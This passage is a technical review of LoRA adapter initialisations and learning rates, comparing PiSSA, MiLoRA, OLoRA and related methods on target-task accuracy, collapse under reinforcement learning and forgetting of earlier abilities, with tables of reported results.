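Small differences remained across ranks. On mathematics with Gemma, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points worse than vanilla LoRA at ranks of 32 and below, and 0.33 points better at rank 256. MiLoRA tended to do better than vanilla LoRA at low ranks and lose the advantage at high ones. Many of these gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are a weak basis for choosing between the methods.

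Li, Lu and Liu checked the same question with a stricter procedure, choosing each method's learning rate on one set of examples and testing on another. With the largest adapters, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.7% on the school mathematics test GSM8K with vanilla LoRA, 83.7% with MiLoRA and 83.2% with PiSSA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.9%, 70.7% and 70.3%. Despite the similar scores on the new task, PiSSA often caused more forgetting.

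### Curvature and the best learning rate

To explain why the best rates differ, Lee and colleagues measured the sharpness of the fine-tuning loss with respect to A and B before training, one weight matrix at a time. For Qwen3-0.6B, the starts with the highest sharpness also needed the lowest learning rates:

| Start | Sharpness relative to vanilla LoRA | Best learning rate relative to vanilla LoRA |
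|---|---|---|
| Non-zero random | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18 times lower |

The sharpness figures come from the query matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. Sharpness varied widely between layers. In layer 20, it was 4.7 for vanilla LoRA, 53.8 for PiSSA and 297.3 for OLoRA, while in layer 26 it was 0.2, 2.3 and 12.3. The ratios between methods stayed fairly steady, so a method's sharpness relative to vanilla LoRA can be a useful guide to choosing a learning rate, even though all layers have to use the same one.

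PiSSA's figures match closely in this model, but the relationship is looser in others. PiSSA was also much sharper than vanilla LoRA in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-1B, yet its best learning rate was only about half of vanilla LoRA's in Llama-2-7B and, depending on the batch size, 1.8 to 3.2 times lower in Gemma-3-1B. Relative sharpness therefore predicts the direction of the learning rate adjustment better than its size.

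The rule that the best rate is inversely proportional to sharpness comes from plain gradient descent. In the one-weight example, a start that was 100 times as sharp made Adam's first step only about 10 times as long. Adam may partly explain why OLoRA and LoRA-GA needed a rate 18 times lower rather than 100 times lower.

When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of 1.1e-3, PiSSA still scored 27.8% on mathematics and 26.9% on programming, while every other method collapsed to nearly zero on at least one of the two. This result is harder to reconcile with the sharpness explanation, because PiSSA should have been among the first to collapse if sharpness at the start decided when training fails. PiSSA's accuracy also fell more gradually than vanilla LoRA's in the Gemma results, although it began to fall at a lower learning rate.

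Sharpness at the start may stop mattering once A and B have moved a long way. In the one-weight example, suppose that Adam raises a and b by a total of 10 each. The weight w then moves by 110 if they started at 1 and 0, and by 163 if they both started at √10, so the ratio has dropped from 6.3 to 1.5. This could explain why PiSSA loses its extra sensitivity at high rates, but not why it did better than the others, and Lee and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

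A model that avoids collapse can also still give wrong answers. In sample answers that Lee and colleagues published, vanilla LoRA at 2e-3 repeated the same few words when asked how many quintets a band could form. PiSSA produced a readable calculation but got 6 instead of 840. These tests measured only the new task, so they don't show whether a model trained with PiSSA at a high rate kept its other abilities.

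Each method's best learning rate tends to be either consistently higher or consistently lower than vanilla LoRA's across tasks. This may be the most useful finding for an engineer, because someone who already knows a good rate for vanilla LoRA can start the search at a half to a tenth of it for PiSSA, and lower still for LoRA-GA. Lee and colleagues estimated the sharpness for one layer's adapters in about ten minutes on a single GPU, far less time than a full sweep takes.

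### The case for special starts

The strongest counterexample is LoRA-One. Like LoRA-GA, it uses the SVD of the first gradient, but it takes the strongest components for both matrices and adds its own scaling and a correction to the gradients. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA-One's developers searched learning rates thoroughly on a Llama model and reported a best score about 2% higher than vanilla LoRA's. The developers were also among the few in the audit who tuned both the learning rate and the batch size for vanilla LoRA. Lee and colleagues didn't test LoRA-One, so their finding that all ten methods perform alike doesn't rule out a real advantage for it.

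LoRA-DA also uses data from the new task to choose the starting directions. This is plausible because an adapter can represent only a few directions, and that data should help identify which ones matter. But the audit lists LoRA-DA among the papers that didn't tune the learning rate for vanilla LoRA, so its reported gains could come from better directions, larger steps or both. Testing each initialisation over a full range of learning rates would separate the two effects.

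*The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) emphasises the size of the updates. Lee and colleagues report that it found the performance of vanilla LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA changed between learning rates of 2e-4 and 2e-5. This gives some support to the idea that PiSSA and MiLoRA work partly as multipliers of the learning rate. If so, engineers could get much of the benefit by raising vanilla LoRA's learning rate.

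An initialisation that learns more at low learning rates can still be useful to someone who can't run a learning-rate sweep. At the four lowest rates in Lee and colleagues' Gemma experiments, PiSSA scored higher than vanilla LoRA at every batch size. However, a rate tuned for vanilla LoRA may be too high for PiSSA. Using such a rate usually lowers accuracy by a few points in supervised fine-tuning, but it can ruin the model in reinforcement learning.

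### Collapse under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each question, and a program checks them against the known solution. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used RLVR to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Before this training, the model averaged 40.5% on six mathematics tests. Afterwards, it averaged 42.5% when trained with standard LoRA, but 18.0% with MiLoRA and 0.2% with PiSSA.

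In *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw the same collapse and investigated its cause. They trained with DAPO, which updates the model using answers generated by a slightly earlier version of it, so each update is reliable only if the model's probabilities stay close to that version's. DAPO removes the incentive to lower a token's probability by more than 20%, or raise it by more than 28%, relative to the earlier version, but a large step can still overshoot these limits. Gradients were larger with PiSSA and MiLoRA than with vanilla LoRA, and the model's probabilities moved much further from the earlier version's.

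A damaged model can recover more easily in supervised fine-tuning than in RLVR because the example answers don't depend on its output. In RLVR, the damaged model generates its own training data. DAPO also discards any question for which every answer is wrong, so a model that no longer solves any questions gets no training signal. This may be why PiSSA doesn't recover.

To test whether the steps were too large, Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training. MiLoRA was then almost as stable as vanilla LoRA, but PiSSA still collapsed late in the run. They also tried the same directions without the singular values, so that B started as uᵢ and A as vᵢᵀ. They call this OLoRA, although it differs from the QR method of that name. Removing the singular values delayed and weakened the collapse for the strongest components, and almost eliminated the instability for the weakest. By their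 analysis, PiSSA's first step is at least σᵣ times as long as the step without singular values, where σᵣ is the smallest singular value in the adapter. In large language models, σᵣ is typically well above 1 at moderate ranks.

This explanation fits MiLoRA less well. Zhang and colleagues' measurements imply that its 16 starting components had a typical strength of about 1.3, so removing the singular values would shorten the first step by only about a quarter. That seems too small to account for such a large difference in stability.

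Yin and colleagues explain MiLoRA's failure differently, arguing that the weakest singular values are so small that the adapter starts near zero, and the gradient then pulls it towards the strongest components. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting values weren't close to zero in their model, and that vanilla LoRA stays stable even though its product starts at exactly zero. Yin and colleagues also found that the updates peaked sharply in the strongest directions, while Zhang and colleagues found that most of the change stayed in the weakest ones. The two groups studied the same model but used different ranks and training lengths, which may explain part of the disagreement.

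Zhang and colleagues propose starting B at zero, as in vanilla LoRA, and filling A with input directions from the SVD of W, without the singular values. The rows of A are then orthonormal, meaning that they are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. One version, LoRA-RLPO, uses the strongest directions, and another, LoRA-RLMO, uses the weakest. The SVD took 3.5 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests after RLVR:

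| Start | 1.5B reasoning model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla LoRA | 62.4% | 30.4% |
| MiLoRA | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| PiSSA | 4.6% | 24.7% |
| LoRA-RLMO (weakest directions) | 63.8% | 32.4% |
| LoRA-RLPO (strongest directions) | 65.0% | 36.0% |

The two models had different earlier training and the tests used different numbers of attempts, so the columns aren't comparable. In the smaller model, LoRA-RLPO beat vanilla LoRA by 2.6 points, slightly less than the standard deviation across vanilla LoRA's runs (3.0). In the larger model, PiSSA's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 44 points, which suggests that it collapsed in some runs and worked reasonably well in others.

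The theory behind the new initialisations is weaker than these results. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far LoRA can end up from full fine-tuning when the learning rate is small. The limit is proportional to ‖I − A₀ᵀA₀‖, the most that this matrix stretches any input, where A₀ is the initial A. They show that this norm takes its smallest possible value, 1, when the rows of A₀ are orthonormal. But it also equals 1 for any A₀ that stretches no input by more than a factor of √2. Vanilla LoRA's random A₀ almost always meets that condition at rank 16 in a layer 1,536 units wide, the width of the attention matrices they analysed, because it typically stretches inputs by a factor of at most 1.1. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an orthonormal A₀ to the default.

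The experiments provide better support. Zhang and colleagues also filled A with orthonormal patterns unrelated to the pretrained weights, such as cosine waves, and these beat vanilla LoRA on most tests. LoRA-RLPO, which uses the same directions as PiSSA, did better still, so the strongest directions aren't harmful in themselves. On the 7-billion-weight model, both LoRA-RLPO and LoRA-RLMO scored higher than vanilla LoRA at learning rates of 1e-6, 1e-5 and 1e-4. This is some evidence that the directions themselves help, since simply multiplying the learning rate would be expected to help at low rates and hurt at high ones.

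The evidence against PiSSA is less complete. Both groups started PiSSA at 1e-5, the learning rate they used for vanilla LoRA, although Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA's best rate for supervised fine-tuning was about 2 to 10 times lower than vanilla LoRA's. Lowering the rate during the run doesn't rule out that 1e-5 was too high, because the early steps are still full-sized. Yin and colleagues tried lower rates but report the results only for vanilla LoRA. Running PiSSA at 1e-6 from the start would show whether it's unsuitable for RLVR or its learning rate was just too high.

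## Whether adapter initialisation protects earlier abilities

An adapter may learn the new task well at many learning rates and still damage earlier abilities at most of those rates. LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but a high learning rate can reverse that. In one set of image experiments, initialising the adapter to protect earlier abilities cut forgetting by more than half. In a language model, the main benefit of this kind of initialisation was that fewer runs failed at a high learning rate.

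Lee and colleagues compared ten LoRA methods but didn't measure forgetting, and they note that the variants may still differ in how much they forget. Two initialisations with the same best score on the new task could leave the model with very different earlier abilities.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Much of LoRA's reputation for protecting earlier abilities comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). The study trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using either raw text or instructions with example answers. It measured earlier abilities by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

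After training on 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on a programming test and 54.5% on tests of earlier abilities. LoRA at rank 256 learned less and forgot less, scoring 22.4% and 61.7%. When trained on programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's best score of about 50% and still forgot less. Lower ranks forgot even less but learned much less.

The results for mathematics were less favourable to LoRA. After 16 epochs of training on mathematics instructions, LoRA at rank 256 scored 56.7% on the earlier tests and full fine-tuning scored 55.9%. Biderman and colleagues concluded that, for mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better balance between learning and forgetting.

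They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, but only for performance on the new task. LoRA's best rates were about ten times higher than those of full fine-tuning. In a two-epoch sweep, no other rate they tried gave LoRA 90% of its best score, while full fine-tuning reached 90% of its own best at two other rates on code and three on mathematics. If some of those rates were lower than the best one, full fine-tuning could have forgotten less while improving only slightly less on the new task. The comparison may therefore overstate LoRA's advantage in limiting forgetting.

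Marek and colleagues found a case where LoRA learned less and forgot more. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics, stopping each run early. Every method used a learning rate of 1e-5, which is very low for LoRA. The low rate probably explains why LoRA learned less, but it would normally reduce forgetting too. LoRA may have trained for longer before early stopping because it was learning more slowly. The experiment used a small model and one run per method, so it shows that LoRA can forget more but not how often this happens.

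### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, traced some of LoRA's forgetting to new directions in the weight matrices. They computed the singular value decomposition of each matrix before and after fine-tuning and looked at the strongest directions in the fine-tuned one. A direction y is an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the old directions xᵢ:

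maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the researcher chooses the threshold ε. A new direction can have a low cosine with every old one, even though the old directions together span the whole space. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a direction equally close to all 4,096 old ones has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

LoRA tends to create intruder directions because it concentrates its changes in a few directions. Suppose an update has a total size of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. If it is spread evenly over 1,600 directions, its strength in each is 0.025. Over 16 directions, the strength is 0.25, which is more likely to be comparable to the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the ten strongest directions in each matrix and found many intruders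 after LoRA and almost none after full fine-tuning.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base with rank-8 adapters on MNLI. After five epochs, the models had similar accuracy at every learning rate tested, but those trained at higher rates had more intruder dimensions and had forgotten more. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, although the researchers trained the full model at only one rate. The rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97 in these runs and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B.

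That correlation could arise simply because higher rates and longer training increase both. To test for cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. The table shows the effect of halving it, as a percentage of the accuracy and the forgetting that the model had before the change:

| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy on the new task | Forgetting |
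|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −0.6% | −45.0% |

In most cases, weakening an intruder reduced forgetting far more than it reduced the new skill. In the control, weakening a pretrained direction of similar strength increased forgetting. But the two changes would have opposite effects even if intruders were no worse than any other part of the update, because weakening an intruder partly undoes the fine-tuning, while weakening a pretrained direction damages the original model. A better test would shrink an equally large part of the update that contains no intruder.

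In RoBERTa, low ranks had the most intruder dimensions, but they also had the highest learning rates. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate at 2.4e-3. Rank 1 therefore trained at 1.2e-3 and rank 64 at about 1.9e-5, a 64-fold difference. Under Chen and colleagues' scaling rule, the rates for these two ranks should differ only eightfold, so the learning rates at low ranks were probably too high relative to those at high ranks.

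The same problem affects their test in which a model learned six tasks in a row, and each adapter was merged into the weights before the next task began. Each task added new intruder dimensions. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks.

The usual initialisations do little to prevent intruder dimensions. Changing the random seed for A made no difference, and adapters initialised with PiSSA also developed them. Shuttleworth and colleagues found far fewer when they initialised A with random directions of equal strength, froze it and trained only B. Because they changed both the initialisation and which matrices they trained, either change could be responsible.

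An adapter's final size may matter more than its initialisation. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified attention model in which LoRA is a small perturbation. Their results suggest that forgetting occurs when the perturbation exceeds a threshold size, with little forgetting below it. If real models behave like this, initialisation can protect earlier abilities only by keeping the adapter small or steering it in a harmless direction.

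### Weak and intermediate components

Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, compared PiSSA and MiLoRA with adapters that start from components of intermediate strength. They took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 11 other datasets for up to 200 epochs, and measured the drop in ImageNet accuracy. The table averages their results for six of the datasets:

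| Start, with position among the 768 components | New-task accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 90.9% | 8.5 |
| Vanilla LoRA | 90.8% | 10.7 |
| PiSSA (from the strongest) | 90.8% | 7.9 |
| From component 128 | 91.1% | 3.2 |
| From component 256 | 91.1% | 3.2 |
| From component 512 | 91.2% | 3.5 |
| MiLoRA (the weakest) | 91.1% | 4.6 |

All the methods learned the new tasks about equally well. Forgetting was lowest with intermediate initialisations and higher at both extremes, and this U-shape became more pronounced with longer training. Vanilla LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

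The strongest components matter most to the pretrained model, which explains the left side of the U. When Quercia and colleagues removed components one at a time without fine-tuning, the damage fell steadily from the strongest component to the weakest. By that measure, MiLoRA should have forgotten the least.

The likely reason it doesn't is that an adapter can leave the directions it starts in. Take a rank-1 adapter that starts as a weak component of strength σ, with output direction u₂ and input direction v₂. Suppose training adds a little of the strongest directions, u₁ and v₁:

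(√σ u₂ + εu₁)(√σ v₂ + δv₁)ᵀ = σu₂v₂ᵀ + √σ δ u₂v₁ᵀ + √σ ε u₁v₂ᵀ + εδ u₁v₁ᵀ

The last term changes the strongest component, even though the frozen matrix still contains it. The two middle terms mix strong and weak directions. Quercia and colleagues measured both kinds of change by expressing the fine-tuned matrix in the directions of the original one. Adapters that started at either end changed the strongest component more than those that started in the middle.

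Adapters initialised from weak components may drift more easily from their starting directions because their starting values are small. In a layer 768 units wide, a component of strength 0.1 gives the adapter entries of about 0.011. At a learning rate of 2e-5, Adam can move a weight that far in about 570 steps, compared with about 1,800 for a component of strength 1. Vanilla LoRA fits this pattern, since B starts at zero and has no starting directions to preserve.

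Quercia and colleagues used a learning rate of 2e-5 for every method in the table. PiSSA takes longer steps at the same rate because its starting values are larger, which could account for part of its extra forgetting. Step length can't explain the whole U-shaped pattern, because MiLoRA takes shorter steps than the intermediate initialisations and still forgot more than they did.

A learning rate too high for OLoRA could explain much of its forgetting, which averaged 35.8 points across all 11 datasets. Quercia and colleagues confirmed that OLoRA also forgot heavily at 5e-6 and 3e-4, but even 5e-6 may be too high. It is only four times lower than 2e-5, whereas Lee and colleagues found that OLoRA needed a rate 18 times lower than vanilla LoRA's on a language model.

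### The same starts in a language model

Quercia and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, using rank 128. They ran PiSSA with its published settings, then raised the learning rate as far as they could and compared several initialisations at that rate. They measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss in predicting the tokens the original model would have chosen, so lower is better. The ± values are standard deviations over four runs.

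| Start | Learning rate | Mathematics | Forgetting | Python | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | Published | 39.5% | 3.26 | 34.3% | 3.19 |
| PiSSA | Raised | 21.3% ± 22.2 | 7.23 | 37.9% | 4.71 |
| From component 1,024 | Raised | 42.8% | 3.84 | 41.7% | 3.63 |
| From component 2,048 | Raised | 42.5% | 3.64 | 42.4% | 3.70 |
| From component 3,072 | Raised | 43.0% | 3.61 | 41.2% | 3.44 |
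| MiLoRA | Raised | 32.0% ± 21.4 | 5.00 | 29.7% ± 19.8 | 5.25 |

At the raised rate, models with intermediate starts learned more and forgot less than those with PiSSA or MiLoRA. PiSSA at its published rate forgot less than all of these, but also learned less. Using an intermediate start with the higher rate therefore increases learning, but causes slightly more forgetting than PiSSA at its published rate.

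MiLoRA's problem at the high learning rate may be that one run in four failed. Its mean of 32.0 and standard deviation of 21.4 are what four runs would give if one scored zero and the other three scored about 42.7%. The Python scores fit the same pattern, with three runs at about 39.6%. If the failed runs also account for the spread in forgetting, the successful ones had a forgetting loss of about 3.6 on both tasks and kept earlier abilities as well as the intermediate starts did.

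On common-sense questions, the choice of initialisation hardly mattered at the raised learning rate. MiLoRA scored 84.3% with a forgetting loss of 3.21, and the intermediate initialisations scored 84.4% to 84.6% with losses of 3.14 to 3.17. The training settings made far more difference. With MiLoRA's published settings, which differ in several ways, the same initialisation scored 74.6% with a forgetting loss of 10.68.

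PiSSA caused less forgetting than vanilla LoRA in the image experiments, but often caused more than other methods in Li, Lu and Liu's comparison. The models, tasks and ways of choosing the learning rate differed, so PiSSA's ranking on forgetting probably depends on the setting.

### Directions that earlier data do not use

How much a component of a weight matrix matters to earlier tasks depends on their inputs as well as on the component's strength. A weak component can matter more than a strong one if many inputs point in its direction and none point in the strong one's. CorDA's knowledge-preserving mode therefore uses data as well as weights to choose components. It runs the model on sample text that represents the abilities to keep, records the inputs to each layer, and starts the adapter from the components that contribute least to the layer's output on that text.

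For an old input z, the adapter adds (α/r)BAz to the layer's output. In the ideal case, every row of A is perpendicular to z, so Az is zero and the adapter doesn't change the layer's output for z, however large B becomes.

The protection weakens once A starts to train, because each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the new inputs to the rows of A. Suppose all the old inputs have a zero in their third entry, and A starts as the single row (0, 0, 1). A new input (1, 0, 1) might change that row to (0.1, 0, 1.1). The adapter then changes the output for the old input (1, 0, 0), which it previously left unchanged. A higher learning rate makes this happen sooner.

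Freezing A would prevent it, but the adapter could respond to new inputs only through the directions it started with. If the new task depends on the same features as the old tasks, those directions may contain little of what the new task needs. In a real model, earlier abilities also use almost every direction to some extent, so engineers can find directions that old data use little, but rarely any that old data don't use at all.

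The sample also has to cover the abilities that engineers want to keep. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) tests a related method, which penalises changes to the adapter where the loss on sample data curves steeply. With plain LoRA, the model lost a substantial part of its earlier abilities, and the penalty recovered about 4 percentage points. Broader sample data reduced forgetting further, while a stronger penalty made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well. The same trade-offs probably apply to an initialisation chosen from sample data, although a penalty acts throughout training rather than only at the beginning.

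### Why a shared learning rate misleads

When two adapters are trained at the same learning rate, the one that takes shorter steps usually learns less and forgets less. It can therefore look safer even if the other adapter would produce the same model at a lower learning rate.

Lin and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on medical calculations at two shared rates. At 1e-6, LoRA averaged 18% on the new task across three models, and full fine-tuning averaged 53%. At 5e-6, the scores were 27% and 56%. The table gives the averages for the two Qwen models:

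| Method | Learning rate | Medical calculations | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1e-6 | 52.2% | 70.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5e-6 | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| LoRA | 1e-6 | 16.0% | 67.4% |
| LoRA | 5e-6 | 20.5% | 66.2% |

At a learning rate of 5e-6, LoRA scored 22 points higher than full fine-tuning on general abilities, but it had learned very little of the new task. Full fine-tuning at 1e-6 was much better at medical calculations and slightly better at everything else. These rates are 20 to 100 times lower than the roughly 1e-4 common for LoRA, so the results don't show how much LoRA forgets once it has learned the task.

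The results for the third model, Gemma3-4B, probably understate how well LoRA preserves general abilities. Its general score with LoRA was 12.41% at both learning rates, compared with 67.3% after full fine-tuning at 1e-6. Forgetting would normally change with the learning rate, so the identical scores look more like a fault in the set-up. The low score reduces LoRA's three-model average for general abilities to 49% at 1e-6.

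Tuning the learning rate for each method gives every method a fair chance to learn the new task, but the rate with the best new-task score may lie just below the point where training fails. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest stable rate for LoRA. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' sweep, higher rates led to more forgetting at similar accuracy, so an engineer who cares about earlier abilities should also test lower ones.

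### An experiment that would separate the effects

Two studies each provide part of the evidence needed. Lee and colleagues tested many initialisations over a wide range of learning rates but measured performance only on the new task. Quercia and colleagues measured forgetting for many initialisations, but their language experiments used only two settings to isolate the effect of the learning rate.

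A fuller experiment would train every initialisation at every learning rate and measure both new-task performance and earlier abilities. Six initialisations, 13 rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3 and three random seeds would take 234 runs. The initialisations should include vanilla LoRA, strong, intermediate and weak components, and directions that sample data use little. Random directions scaled to the same size as the pretrained ones would show whether the choice of direction matters. Each run should continue until the new-task score stops improving, because a fixed number of steps would favour the initialisations that learn fastest. The tests of earlier abilities should include written answers, where high rates do the most damage.

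Researchers could then plot forgetting against improvement on the target task for each initialisation, with one point per learning rate. If two initialisations give the same curve but reach each point at different learning rates, switching between them only has the effect of multiplying the learning rate. If one curve shows less forgetting for the same improvement, that initialisation protects earlier abilities.

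Comparisons of adapter initialisations should also report the safe learning-rate range for each one, meaning the rates that give nearly the best gain on the target task while keeping forgetting below a stated limit. Suppose an initialisation comes within 2 points of its best gain at rates from 5e-5 to 8e-4, but forgetting stays below a 3-point limit only up to 1e-4. Its safe range is 5e-5 to 1e-4, a factor of 2, although it learns well over a factor of 16. Failed runs should be counted separately, because instability that ruins one run in four needs a different remedy from slight forgetting in every run.

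## Training methods that tolerate a wider range of learning rates

Engineers can make fine-tuning less sensitive to the learning rate by changing the schedule, giving parts of the network different rates, or changing the loss or the training data. Replay, which mixes in text like the pretraining data, has the best evidence of protecting earlier abilities at high rates without giving up the new skill, although it comes mostly from very small models. Most of the other methods have evidence either of protecting earlier abilities or of preserving the new skill, but not both. Unlike sharpness-aware pretraining, all of these methods work with an ordinary checkpoint.

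### Warm-up

Most fine-tuning runs begin with warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first steps. According to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, warm-up steadies early training, either by moving the model to flatter regions of the loss before the largest updates or by limiting the unstable updates that Adam can produce at first. This can help a model learn the new task at a high peak rate.

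There is little sign that warm-up also protects earlier abilities. In Joshi and colleagues' main sweep, every run raised the learning rate over the first tenth of training, and the runs that peaked at 1e-4 still caused heavy forgetting. In Ren and colleagues' long run on mathematics, the worst dip in general abilities came during warm-up.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

Warm-up ends after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the model has adapted to the new data. FINCH, the schedule proposed in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, sets the rate from the training loss instead. It is based on a limit on how far one step can raise the loss on old data:

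forgetting per step ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Here L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. A small step of gradient descent changes the model's old predictions by at most a constant times the learning rate times the length of the gradient. The gradient is long only if the model's probabilities are far from those in the new data, and that distance is at most proportional to the square root of the loss.

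FINCH keeps the first term constant by lowering the rate when the loss is high:

η = min(η_base / √L̄, 5e-5)

L̄ is a running average of the batch losses, in which the newest batch counts for a tenth. (The full rule also adds a tiny constant to L̄.) With η_base = 1e-5, two points in a run might look like this:

- L̄ = 4 gives η = 1e-5 / 2 = 5e-6, so η√L̄ = 1e-5.
- L̄ = 0.25 gives η = 1e-5 / 0.5 = 2e-5, so η√L̄ = 1e-5.

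The cap of 5e-5 takes over once the average loss falls below 0.04.

The experiments covered instructions in Galician, chemistry questions, and facts about invented authors, each with two models. Summed over the six combinations, standard SFT lost 61.9 points on four tests of earlier abilities and FINCH lost 3.9, a reduction of about 93%. The table shows the results for the invented authors, with the average change on the earlier tests in points:

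| Method | Qwen3-4B, new task | Qwen3-4B, earlier tests | Llama-3-8B, new task | Llama-3-8B, earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT at a fixed low rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

On Qwen3-4B, FINCH also reduced the drop on TruthfulQA from 13.9 points to 2.6. Tighter gradient clipping was not an adequate substitute, because thresholds low enough to prevent much of the forgetting also badly hurt performance on the new task.

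The theory doesn't fully explain these results. The limit holds for plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which cancels most of the effect of gradient size. A high loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean a long step. FINCH may work simply because it keeps the rate low while the new text is still unfamiliar, which is when Rofin and colleagues found that most feature drift occurs.

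The comparison may also overstate FINCH's advantage. The table shows the SFT run with the best new-task score, and choosing runs that way can select a needlessly harmful learning rate. A run between the two SFT settings might have done much better. The evidence therefore supports both good target gain and good retention when η_base is well tuned, but these comparisons don't show how far η_base can be from its best value before either gets worse.

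### Different rates within the network

Howard and Ruder's layer-by-layer rates improved accuracy on the new task, but they didn't measure forgetting. Their ratio of 2.6 between neighbouring layers also can't be used in a deep model, because the rate ten layers below the top would be about 14,000 times lower, which would practically freeze most of the network. Philip Kenneweg and colleagues instead searched for a separate rate for every layer of BERT. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* points out that this takes a great deal of compute in modern language models, because every layer adds another rate to tune and every trial is a full fine-tuning run.

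In *One Rate Is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) vary the learning rate inside each LoRA adapter. An adapter of rank r is the sum of r components, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. When they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics with a single rate, the fastest component in a typical adapter changed about twice as fast as the slowest. In the most uneven 1% of adapters, it changed more than eight times as fast. The components that were fastest early in training stayed fastest, so a few of them came to dominate the adapter's correction to the weights.

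Their method, AnLR-LoRA, multiplies the learning rate of component k by

sₖ ∝ cₖ^β / νₖ^α

where νₖ is how fast the component's contribution is changing and cₖ is how consistent its recent gradients have been. The exponents α and β set the strength of each effect. The method then rescales the multipliers so that they average 1 within the adapter. Suppose an adapter has two components with speeds of 4 and 1 and equally consistent gradients, and α is 1. The fast one then trains at 0.4 times the shared rate and the slow one at 1.6 times.

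On eight common-sense tests with Llama-2-7B, ordinary LoRA's average accuracy varied by 16.5 points across the learning rates tested and peaked at 77.6%. AnLR-LoRA scored higher at every rate, and its lead grew as the rate moved away from the best one. It reached 81.0% in the main comparison, so tuning LoRA's rate alone wouldn't have closed the gap. The gains were smaller with other initialisations. On school mathematics, the method added 0.4 points to PiSSA and 1.3 to MiLoRA.

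This is good evidence of robust gains on the target task, but Wang and colleagues didn't test earlier abilities. AnLR-LoRA could either reduce or increase forgetting. It spreads the correction over more directions, which might produce fewer of the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting. But an adapter that learns more at a poorly chosen rate may change the rest of the model more.

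### Less weight on improbable tokens

Lin and colleagues blame much of the forgetting on hard tokens, to which the model gives a low probability. Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), multiplies each token's loss by

w = p^(1/τ)

where p is the model's current probability for the token. The constant τ is set for each batch from the typical loss in it, and a minimum weight keeps hard tokens from dropping out altogether. The weights change as the model learns, so a token counts for more once it has become easier to predict.

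In ordinary SFT, the push to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so a token with a probability of 1% gets about ten times the push of one with 90%. If τ = 1 and we ignore the minimum, TALR multiplies the first push by 0.01 and the second by 0.9, so the hard token gets about a ninth of the easy token's push.

The table shows how this worked for medical calculations, averaged over three models:

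| Training | Medical calculations | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| SFT at 5e-6 | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| TALR at 5e-6 | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| SFT at 1e-6 | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| TALR at 1e-6 | 50.1% | 71.7% |

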